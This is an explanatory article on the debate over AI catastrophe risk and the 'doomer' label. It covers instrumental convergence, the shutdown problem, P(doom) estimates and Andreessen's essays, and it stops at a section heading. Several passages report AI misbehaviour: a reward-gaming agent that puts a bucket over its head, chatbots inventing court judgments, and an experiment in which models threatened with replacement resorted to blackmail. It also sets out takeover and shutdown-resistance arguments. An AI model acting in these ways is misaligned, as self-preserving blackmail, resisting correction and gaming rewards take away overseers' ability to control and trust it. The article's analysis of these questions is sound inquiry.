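# AI Doomers and Techno-Optimists: Why Some Observers Think Fears of AI Catastrophe Are Overblown

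## What the two sides claim

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some people who build AI and many academics think the chance of one is high enough to act on now. Their opponents, who sometimes call them "doomers", think the warnings are overblown. These skeptics include investors who want faster development and critics who distrust those investors, and they often agree on little except that the warnings are overblown.

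The best-known version of the warning is a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the American non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Leaders of Meta did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement contains no probability, date or policy. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also left open most of what people now argue about.

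### The argument for catastrophe

Why would anyone expect a computer program to threaten humanity? The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, laid out the reasoning in six premises. It shortens to four steps:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its makers intended.
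3. A capable system with such goals would resist correction, since correction would keep it from reaching them.
4. Humans might be unable to stop it.

Carlsmith argues that the human brain is nowhere near a hard limit on ability. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips cycle roughly ten million times faster. Speed alone proves little, but it makes it odd to expect a ceiling at the human level. Some skeptics are unconvinced, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, who argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or whether they are possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough.

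The worry about goals starts with how developers train AI. They reward behaviour that looks right, but what they reward can differ from what they want. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects examples, though he doubts that they support the larger argument. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept gathering keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful. Greater intelligence would not necessarily fix this. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about what is possible, and does not estimate how likely a particular training method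 is to go wrong.

Thorstad objects that the goals in the tomato and chest cases are not nearly wrong enough to support the catastrophe argument, which needs a system that would accept the end of human control to achieve its goals. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would also have the wrong goals, but it wouldn't kill anyone. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models can recognise a monstrous reading of an instruction, but weaker evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task, because a system that can describe good conduct may not act that way.

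The argument that AI would resist correction rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Bostrom argues that an agent with any goal that extends into the future has a reason, even without a fear of death, to stop people from switching it off or changing that goal. If its goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever, for example, either action would mean fewer digits get calculated.

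That last part matters because a common first objection is that AI has no wants. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that this was his main argument in January 2025. He now considers it one of the arguments people make before looking for the replies. Bostrom would reply that most people feel no drive to file a tax return, but do it because not filing would interfere with other things they care about. An AI agent could likewise protect itself without feeling any drive to do so.

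Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that this doesn't determine what an agent will do. He points out that money is useful for most of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument has to show that AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems on the subject show this.

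The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a position somewhere between the two in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He models ignorance about an AI's goals by supposing that they are assigned at random, with none favoured in advance. An instrumental goal is then convergent if an agent with random goals is more likely than not to pursue it. By that test, there is some truth in the claim that AI agents will seek power, but the claim often predicts little, because one frequently cannot tell which options give an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is awkward for skeptics, since the catastrophe argument is about exactly that kind of agent. However, developers choose how an AI is trained, so its goals are not random. If training reliably instils something like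 Thorstad's scruples about banks, the convergence result does not apply. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how hard it is to give AI the intended goals, which Tarsney considers an open question.

The obvious proposal for stopping such a system is to turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that pessimists must then show that it is difficult to design an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to catastrophe, doesn't try to block the request, and is otherwise good at its job. It concludes that existing arguments for this difficulty need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Carlsmith is concerned because the failure would be unlike an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a strategic agent would work against the people trying to contain it.

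In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) questions the last step in the argument for extinction. Even if a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) had a motive to kill humans and people failed to shut it down, he argues, someone would still have to explain how every human being would die. He has never seen a good explanation. His point is stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions that humans would survive but no longer be in charge.

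The combined probability of a chain like this also falls quickly with each step. Someone who gave each of Carlsmith's six premises a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would end up below 5%. Carlsmith estimated the total at about 5% by 2070 in 2021, and raised it to over 10% a year later. So two people can agree that every step is more likely than not and still disagree about whether the conclusion is alarming. Carlsmith also says that his total covers only this one route to catastrophe.

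### What "overblown" can mean

A skeptic may think that the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe is too high, that the predicted date is too early, or that the proposed remedy would do more harm than the risk. People switch between these objections, sometimes within a single interview, but each objection needs a different answer.

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, put the chance of human extinction from AI at about one in 10 million over a century. He gave the estimate in a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. If the probability is that low, it hardly matters when superintelligence arrives.

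Ng is better known for arguing that the danger is too distant to work on now. In a February 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem hundreds of years from now, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison in a 2017 talk that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) wrote up. His evidence in 2015 was that translation software had taken in more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people did, so human learning must work differently. This was a fair description of translation software at the time, but a poor guide to the language models that followed. QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades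 Away* (2026) reported that by March 2026 he thought human-level general AI was decades off. In 2015 he had spoken of centuries or even millennia, but he was talking about AI turning evil, which need not happen at the same time.

The Mars comparison assumes plenty of warning as well as a distant date, because overpopulation there would build up visibly over generations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, preferred a comparison with pandemics, which few people were thinking about before COVID-19. Estimates of the date also depend heavily on starting assumptions. In a forum exchange, *The basic argument for AI safety*, one side argues that anyone honest about their uncertainty must allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. The other starts from well under 1% for any given decade and wants evidence before going higher.

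Someone who takes the risk seriously can still object to the proposed remedies. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, makes an economic objection, arguing that safety rules would hurt small companies that cannot absorb the cost. Another objection is that a pause would itself be dangerous. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* assumes that a pause would drive development into secret laboratories and delay the well-behaved superintelligence that could protect humanity from other threats. Its default settings give each of 12 secret labs a 38% chance of disaster and require all of them to succeed, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.62¹², or 99.7%. For open development, the risk per lab drops to 8% and one success is enough for everyone. These settings guarantee that a pause looks more dangerous. The calculation also treats the secret labs' failures as independent.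 Pessimists would most dispute its assumption that one open lab's success would protect everyone from the other open labs' mistakes.

### Who the skeptics are

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and see slowing it down as the real harm. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) places the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks in this camp, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, close to it.

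Some scientists, including Ng and Yann LeCun, doubt the argument. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and has spent years telling them that their fears are overblown.

Others, most prominently the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology whose effects will depend on how people adopt it.

Other critics put present harms first. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and treats talk of extinction as ideological cover for surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few hands.

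The skeptics disagree with each other. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, whereas Marcus presumes that it will come eventually and doubts only that it would kill everyone. Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, expects "the most magical age in human history", which is roughly the sales pitch that the present-harms critics object to. They also disagree about who gains from the warnings. Accelerationists suspect that the warnings are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, while Marcus complains that each new warning brings in more venture capital. News that superintelligence was two years away would badly weaken Newport's case but not Marcus's objection about extinction, and an accelerationist might well celebrate it. The number of prominent skeptics is therefore weak evidence for the strength of any one objection.

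### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The term began as shorthand on the online forum LessWrong around 2009 and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Amanda Shendruk, 2026) lists figures from "above zero" for Altman to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Amodei at 10–25%. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity.

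It is tempting to read such a list as a scoreboard. But the figures often refer to different events over different periods:

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | over 10% | AI that seeks power permanently disempowers humanity | by 2070 |
| Andrew Ng, 2023 | 1 in 10 million | AI causes human extinction | a century |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takes over | no fixed date |
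| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die, from a takeover or otherwise | within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | within 10 years of powerful AI |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade |

*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the probability estimates of Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. They are consistent with one another, and a journalist could truthfully report his P(doom) as 20% or as 46%.

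The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10% chance over one decade would grow to about 65% over a century. Nobody thinks the risk is constant, but the difference gives an idea of how ambiguous an estimate without a date can be. Dates also change in retelling. Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026, and a week later Shendruk was discussing the chance that AI would destroy humanity by 2030.

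People also attach different conditions to their estimates. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that some people mean the overall chance of doom and others mean the chance if someone builds superintelligence. A person who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to be built, but deadly if it is, could honestly give a very low number or a very high one. Estimates also depend on whether the speaker has allowed for other people's opinions. In 2024 Hinton put the risk above 50% on his own view of the evidence, and at 10–20% after accounting for those who disagreed.

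Clearer definitions would fix some of this, but they would not make the numbers checkable. Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that to test a forecast, forecasters usually name a measurable event, set a deadline and wait, which is little use when the event is everyone's death. He quotes Hinton's recent remark that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Shendruk concludes that P(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", which seems right. Carlsmith calls his own estimate highly unstable but would still rather have one. He argues that people who can influence the future are betting on it whether or not they write down the odds, and that a skeptic who calls 10% too high also has a number in mind.

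## The word "doomer"

"Doomer" is slang for an extreme pessimist. In the dispute over AI, it has become a common and usually hostile name for anyone who warns of catastrophe. The word is far older than the dispute. Merriam-Webster's entry for *doomer*, last updated in July 2025, quotes "doomer of bad-boding fates" from a late 16th-century play by Robert Greene. The modern use developed on internet forums where people argued about whether civilisation was about to collapse.

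### How the word reached AI

An early example comes from the Y2K scare, when many people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Two days later, Ken Winters wrote on the newsgroup comp.software.year-2000 that "the doomers" had enjoyed a head start of three to five years in writing books and collecting alarming stories. People who weren't worried had little reason to write until the panic was well under way. On This Day Pre-Y2K (2000) preserves the post. Winters was probably right, and in general the people who write first about a possible disaster are mostly the ones who expect it.

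The word "doomer" became common on forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production was about to decline permanently. On 23 February 2005, a member of one forum sorted its best-known posters into optimists, moderates and doomers, and said doomers thought it was "all over for the human race". A month later, another member objected to a friend calling himself a doomer, arguing that nobody who thought effort was futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts, as the friend had. So people have been arguing for over twenty years about whether a doomer is someone who has given up.

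In Peak Oil Debunked's *CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (July 2006), a writer using the name Doctor Doom described leaving the movement. Doctor Doom had met fatalists, who thought nothing could be done, and "powerdowners", who wanted industrial society to wind down and become more like a farming one. The writer came to think that both groups had overlooked how much energy people waste and how many alternatives to oil they could combine. Doomers then called the writer an optimist, their word for anyone who did not think collapse and mass death were inevitable. But the writer still believed that oil production was at or very near its peak and wanted immediate action.

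By 2009 the word had spread beyond the forums. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) told readers of a local Canadian website about a Toronto Star story on two survivalists preparing for life after oil. The same year, the environmental writer David Holmgren said that people who predicted famine and war were speaking up despite being dismissed as Malthusian "or just 'doomer'" (quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *doomer*).

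The meme came later, in September 2018, when users of the message board 4chan began posting a cartoon of a "doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. It belonged to a family of caricatures modelled on "boomer". A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that climate catastrophe was no longer avoidable, and the discussion that followed introduced the word to people who had never visited 4chan. Peak-oil doomers had held a theory about energy and often stored food, but by then the word mainly described a hopeless mood.

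People probably began to apply the word to AI in about 2022. The accelerationist movement, whose members call their opponents "doomers" and "decels", goes back at least to a newsletter of May 2022. A clear example is from 9 April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when Proof In Progress' *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023) remarked that the chatbot's "critics (read: "AI doomers")" were getting louder, which suggests that the writer expected readers to know the term already. By July 2025, Merriam-Webster gave AI and the climate as its two examples of what a doomer might be pessimistic about.

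In Washington, the word became part of election politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported in April that super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) were calling the AI safety community "doomers". Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Donald Trump backed these groups, which accused its members of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

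According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump went further on 14 September 2026, calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and putting them in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. His preferred word was "hoax", which implies that the people spreading the warnings are lying, whereas a doomer may be sincere and merely too gloomy.

### Three views under one name

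An introductory guide, *What is an "AI doomer"?*, separates the views that can earn someone the label:

1. **Plausible:** catastrophe is likely enough that people should give something up to prevent it.
2. **Probable:** catastrophe is what will most likely happen, though it is still worth trying to prevent.
3. **Certain:** catastrophe is inevitable, so there is no point in trying.

Anyone who signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* thinks catastrophe is at least plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think it is probable. Hardly anyone in the AI debate thinks it is certain, although that attitude is familiar from arguments about climate change. One of Merriam-Webster's examples of the word "doomer" is a reporter's description of climate doomers who think "we are all cooked anyway".

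The dictionary entry shows how easily people confuse the views. It defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that nothing can be done. But in its example from January 2025, critics used "AI doomers" for prominent supporters of a Californian bill to regulate AI, who presumably believed that something could be done.

The confusion matters because an argument that works against one view can fail against another. An article on Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted enormous famines in the 20th century. The famines never came, because agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled. The article calls both men fatalists who think there is nothing to do but wait for death. That is wrong about Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone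 Dies*. The title makes the deaths conditional on building the AI, and he wants people not to build it.

The comparison with Ehrlich is still a reasonable warning against overconfidence. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, and the oldest of them are now about four. If they all start school safely, that will count somewhat against his judgement. It would count very little against Joseph Carlsmith, who puts the chance of disaster at only a little over 10% and so expects it not to happen. A long list of failed prophecies may be a reason to start from a lower estimate, but it can't show that a 10% risk isn't worth trying to reduce.

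Trump's remarks in September had the same problem. He assured a conference in Los Angeles by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over". The same day, he had attacked the heads of AI companies who were asking for restraint. His assurance contradicts people who predict a takeover. But Dario Amodei, whose own estimate is well below 50%, could agree that the robots probably won't take over and still want safety rules, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. To answer him, Trump would have to argue that the chance is far smaller or that the rules would do too much harm. He did argue that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China, which is a much better reply to Amodei than the one about robots.

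### What the label does in an argument

Calling Amodei a "doomer" invites the listener to explain his opinion by his character, rather than dispute his claim that there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Some critics do this openly. According to Big Think, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz attributes the doomer narrative to a human tendency to obsess over fear. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, treats the warnings as a new version of old stories about the end of the world, and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

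Thelot's conclusion does not follow, because explaining why people believe something does not show whether it is true. For example, people have feared plagues for thousands of years, partly because of religion and anxiety, but plagues have also killed a great many people.

However, psychology is sometimes relevant. If someone's P(doom) figure is based on intuition, it is fair to ask whether that person is gloomy about everything. This question is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's 95% than to the argument that AI would resist being shut down, since a reader can check each step of that argument without knowing anything about its author. The same scrutiny applies to optimists, because an investor's cheerfulness about AI is no better as evidence than a researcher's dread.

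The label also groups together people who disagree. Proof In Progress named Timnit Gebru alongside Yudkowsky as a leader of the AI alignment community, which tries to give AI the goals its makers intend. Gebru is a computer scientist known for work on the present harms of AI, and is one of the fiercest critics of talk about extinction. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* covers the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and concludes that doomers have "no evidence and no nuance". Harari and Harris had compared AI with social media and argued that AI could swallow human culture. Refuting that claim would not refute the argument about shutdown.

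Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist at Yale who studies the AI safety scene around San Francisco, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that many of the experts he met were both excited and worried about AI. Many are keen on new technology in general but make an exception for AI, so the word "doomer" leaves out their enthusiasm.

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". The concern had some basis, since an online account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about Yudkowsky's book. But Altman had himself signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which makes him a "doomer" in the broadest sense of the word.

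Lehane's remark also shows how the word can discourage people from speaking. If listeners associate doomers with firebombs, or with a paid "industrial complex", an engineer or official with moderate worries has a reason to keep them private. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, described "doomer" to TechTarget as a "group signifier". Speakers use it to show that they belong to the accelerationist side and to place the other person on the opposing one. People already in the AI safety movement can probably speak up despite the label, since the movement's organisations were paying for videos and training online creators in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The label is likely to be a stronger deterrent for people with no movement behind them.

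Doomers have pressured dissenters too. Readers of the ex-doomer's essay in 2006 complained that a leading peak-oil forum shouted down or banned people who disagreed.

The size of these effects is unknown, because there appears to be no published experiment on how the word "doomer" changes what listeners believe. A simple experiment would show two groups the same warning, attributed to "an AI doomer" for one group and to "a researcher who thinks AI catastrophe is possible" for the other, and then ask both how convincing they found it. The nearest thing to evidence is an anecdote about a video title. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail, and it did poorly. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which was also in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This suggests that one word can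 greatly affect how much attention a video gets, but it is little evidence of how a word affects belief.

### The case for the word

There are decent reasons to say "doomer" anyway. It is short, and the people it describes have not agreed on another name. "AI safety" also covers people who work on making chatbots more reliable and don't expect AI to kill anyone. Yudkowsky has promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is clear, but few people want to say it aloud. The worried side also made "P(doom)" its own standard measure, so it has little reason to object that "doom" is its opponents' word.

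Some people also choose the label. Outside the AI debate, Doctor Doom did so for a while, and SJ Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) discussed disaster preparedness on a podcast called Doomer Optimism. TechTarget notes that some people in the AI debate call themselves doomers, but Kaplan had never heard anyone in AI safety do it.

The word is sometimes accurate. A person who is almost sure of human extinction is forecasting doom, and "concerned" would be a strange description of that view. "Doomer" fits Yudkowsky's forecast reasonably well, as long as nobody takes it to mean that he has given up, but it fits Carlsmith badly.

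### Other names for both sides

People who expect disaster have long had names for those who don't. On This Day Pre-Y2K's *Y2K Glossary* records that Y2K doomers called anyone who expected little harm a "polly", after Pollyanna, the relentlessly cheerful heroine of a children's book. They also used "DWGI", short for "Doesn't Want to Get It", which the glossary explains as someone who knew the facts and could understand them but found them too unbearable to accept. That label has the same fault as explaining AI warnings by ancient anxieties, and the people supposedly in denial turned out to be right.

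"Decel", short for decelerationist, is better than "doomer" in one respect, because it refers to a policy, which a person either supports or doesn't. But accelerationists also use it for the degrowth movement, so people who want less economic activity overall get the same label as someone who wants faster progress in medicine and energy but slower progress towards superintelligence.

"Accelerationist" also refers to a policy, and many accelerationists chose the label themselves. Marc Andreessen, for example, put "e/acc" on his social media profile. The label can mislead when other people apply it. Basu writes that Trump "has been an AI accelerationist from the start", which is fair if it means that he wants AI built quickly. But Kaplan describes an accelerationist position on which human extinction would be good because intelligence itself would advance in the universe. Basu links Trump's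 enthusiasm to beating China, a booming stock market and big construction projects. It would be unfair to attribute the position Kaplan describes to Trump because of a shared label, just as it would be unfair to treat Carlsmith as a fatalist.

"Booster" is a fair word for someone who promotes AI, but it suggests a salesman and so shifts attention from the person's argument to their motive. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink* divides the debate into Accelerationists, Doomers, Skeptics and Cheerleaders, a term similar to "booster". The author, a Skeptic, seems to have given their own group the most flattering name.

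The proposed replacements for "doomer" have had little success. Nevin Freeman, who looked for an alternative, settled on "AI prepper". It sounds friendlier, but preppers store food to survive a disaster, which would not help against extinction. *Prepping as implicit activism*, a study of survivalist writing, contrasts prepping with conventional activism, which sets out to change society collectively. Most people who warn about AI are activists in this conventional sense, because they want laws, treaties or different engineering. The name is also already used by The AI Prepper, a newsletter launched in 2026 that opens with online posts advising people to learn to forage and stock up on supplies.

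"AI risk skeptic" is a better term because it at least names something the person doubts, but it doesn't specify which risk. *AI Doomer Doublethink* was written by a self-described skeptic who thinks AI is harming people now, through disinformation, faulty face recognition and much else. Calling that writer skeptical of AI risk would be misleading without the word "catastrophe". Even with that word, the term would cover both people who think catastrophe is nearly impossible and people who think it is merely far off.

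Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed labels based on P(doom): "AGI risk fractionalists" for people below 2%, "AGI-wary" for around 2–20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20–80% and "AGI-grim" for anything higher. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) These labels separate Carlsmith from Yudkowsky, which "doomer" fails to do. But Geoffrey Hinton would be "AGI-alarmed" on his own reading of the evidence and "AGI-wary" after allowing for the opinions of others. For most purposes it is easier to skip the label and describe the person's view, including what they expect to happen and by when.

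## Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen helped create one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. On 6 June 2023, a week after the release of the *Statement on AI Risk*, he published "Why AI Will Save the World", a 7,000-word answer to people worried about AI. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

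In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) rejects four common fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs and cause crippling inequality. He accepts a fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published four months later, defends technology and markets in general. Only a few of its lines concern AI, including one that compares slowing AI down to murder.

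Both essays are polemics, and Andreessen writes at length about his opponents' motives, dividing his opponents into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "bootleggers". Three of his arguments don't depend on anyone's motives: that AI has no will of its own, that fear of it is a moral panic, and that slowing it causes deaths.

### AI as mathematics and code

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because it attributes to a machine something that only living things have. His reasoning is roughly this:

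1. Living things have drives, including a drive to survive, because evolution gave them those drives.
2. AI did not evolve. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.
3. So AI has no goals of its own, and is no more likely to come alive and attack people than a toaster is.

The argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on software being alive or feeling any drives, as Nick Bostrom's comparison with tax returns suggests. A toaster is a poor comparison because it never has to choose between ways of getting something done. The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended a more careful version of the claim, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.

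The words "controlled by people" are harder to accept, because the dispute is about whether people will stay in control. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, pointed out that chatbots had already made up court judgments and described them as real, although nobody had designed them to. These errors are far from catastrophic, but they show that a company can own a program without controlling everything it does. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, then insists a few pages later that AI is only code. Andreessen presumably means that the tutor will behave as a compassionate person would. If so, he should let his opponents call an AI power-hungry in the same sense.

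Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complained in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that Andreessen psychoanalyses the people who voice concerns instead of answering them. He does give more space to apocalyptic cults than to his argument that fear of AI rests on a category error. But he also asks good questions about what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone.

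Parts of the argument for AI catastrophe can be tested, although testing the whole argument would risk causing the catastrophe. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave an AI system a goal and threatened to replace it, and the system resorted to blackmail. In 2026, Andreessen pointed out that Anthropic had traced blackmail by its Claude models to writing about dangerous AI in their training data, and he blamed doomers for writing it. He advised against building killer AI or training it on such stories.

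He may well be right about the cause. But the explanation fits badly with his comparison of AI to a toaster, because it means that a program that isn't alive picked up harmful behaviour its makers had not intended. His question about the danger zone is still fair, because few people who warn about AI have named a result that would make them stop worrying. Andreessen's own forecasts, which include cures for all diseases and travel between the stars, are no easier to check, because he gives no dates for them.

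### The moral-panic argument

The historical argument is one of the most common objections to worrying about AI:

1. Every important new technology has set off a panic in which people expected it to destroy society or the world.
2. Those panics were unfounded.
3. The warnings about AI look like the earlier panics.
4. So the warnings about AI are probably unfounded too.

This is a stronger version than the one Andreessen gives. He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. He concludes only that panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern and makes it harder to deal with. That is easy to agree with, but a skeptic needs the stronger version to show that fear of catastrophe is overblown.

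Skeptics can cite a long record of failed alarms. Andreessen lists electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet among the technologies that people once feared, and refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old warnings about new technology. The archive includes the worries of Norbert Wiener, a mathematician, about intelligent machines decades before ChatGPT. Andreessen also recalls the fears of mass unemployment that have recurred since the mechanical loom. The supposed cause was outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019, he writes, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Other skeptics add alarms about overpopulation, global cooling, violent video games and coffee.

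The best-known reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander in 2024, after he came across a long social media thread that cited historical fears of coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and said he could not understand why intelligent people found it convincing. He argued that one false alarm proves only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. He compared the argument to saying that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

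Alexander then looked for a better argument behind it. People might mean that most technologies turn out fine, but then it is strange that they also cite global cooling and overpopulation, which aren't technologies. They might mean that prophecies of doom always fail, but the prophets of overpopulation predicted mass death rather than the end of humanity, and mass death has happened, for instance in the Black Death and the Second World War. Or they might use a single example to remind the listener of hundreds of others. That would be a real argument if someone had shown that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, but Alexander thinks nobody has done such a count and that it may be impossible.

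To his credit, he found the same fault on his own side. Stuart Russell likes to tell the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is no more informative about superintelligence than the coffee example.

How someone chose the examples matters as much as how many there are. If a researcher drew 50 past alarms at random and 48 proved false, that would suggest most alarms are false. A collection of false alarms, however large, can't show what share of all alarms are false. Jacobs asked where in the Pessimists Archive he could find the people who correctly predicted harm.

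Public health scientists did warn about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but companies went on selling it for decades while it poisoned children. Alexander's other examples of dangers that people took too lightly include tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin. He adds that even the coffee alarm was partly right. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people did organise in them before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

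In other cases the harm stayed small because people acted on the warnings. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the example of the ozone layer in his November 2023 reply to Andreessen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were damaging it, yet the warning about it would appear on a list of failed predictions as another false alarm. The Y2K scare may be another example, since programmers had spent years repairing the code, and people still disagree about how much would have failed without them.

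A skeptic can cite these same cases as evidence that societies are fairly good at fixing the problems they cause. Andreessen argues that technology did much of the fixing, for example when the Green Revolution averted famine. However, people could watch the ozone layer thinning and had years to respond. That precedent would be reassuring if AI became dangerous gradually and visibly, but much less so if people could not correct a system after the first serious mistake.

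The historical record also can't include human extinction, because nobody would survive to write it down. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each run a 20% risk of destroying themselves with a new invention. About 800 survive, and the historians in all 800 can truthfully report that no invention has wiped out their civilisation. They would report the same thing if the risk had been zero. So humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

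Skeptics shouldn't concede too much to this point. If an invention had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it, and electric lighting and radio caused no such disaster. A long run of inventions without even a near miss is good evidence that most inventions are safe. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because on a few occasions one person's caution may have prevented a nuclear war.

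### What an alarm is worth

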